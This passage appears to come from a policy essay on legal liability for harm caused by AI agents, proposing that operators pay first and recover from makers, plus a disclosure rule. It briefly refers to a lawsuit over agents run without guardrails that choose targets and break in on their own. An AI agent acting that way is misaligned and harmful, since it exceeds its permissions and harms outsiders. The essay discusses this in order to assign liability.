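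The LASST suit could establish whether a company that starts agents without guardrails knowingly causes a break-in when the agents choose the target themselves. But the judge may dismiss the case because LASST was not the victim, or the parties may settle. Either outcome would leave the question open.

A legislature could settle more by deciding separately who first pays an outsider harmed by an agent and who finally bears the loss. The operator would pay first, since it is the easiest party to find. It could then recover from the maker or infrastructure provider the cost of any harm that party could have prevented more cheaply than the operator could. A contract couldn't cap the amount recovered for faults that only the maker can correct. Small operators would probably need insurance, because they would have to pay before recovering anything, and makers would probably raise their prices.

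Such a law would also need something like the EU's disclosure rule for claims between businesses. To recover the $34,200, the furniture company would have to prove that the ordering tool had no field for units on the day of the order. The maker may have added one since, and may hold the only copy of the old version.
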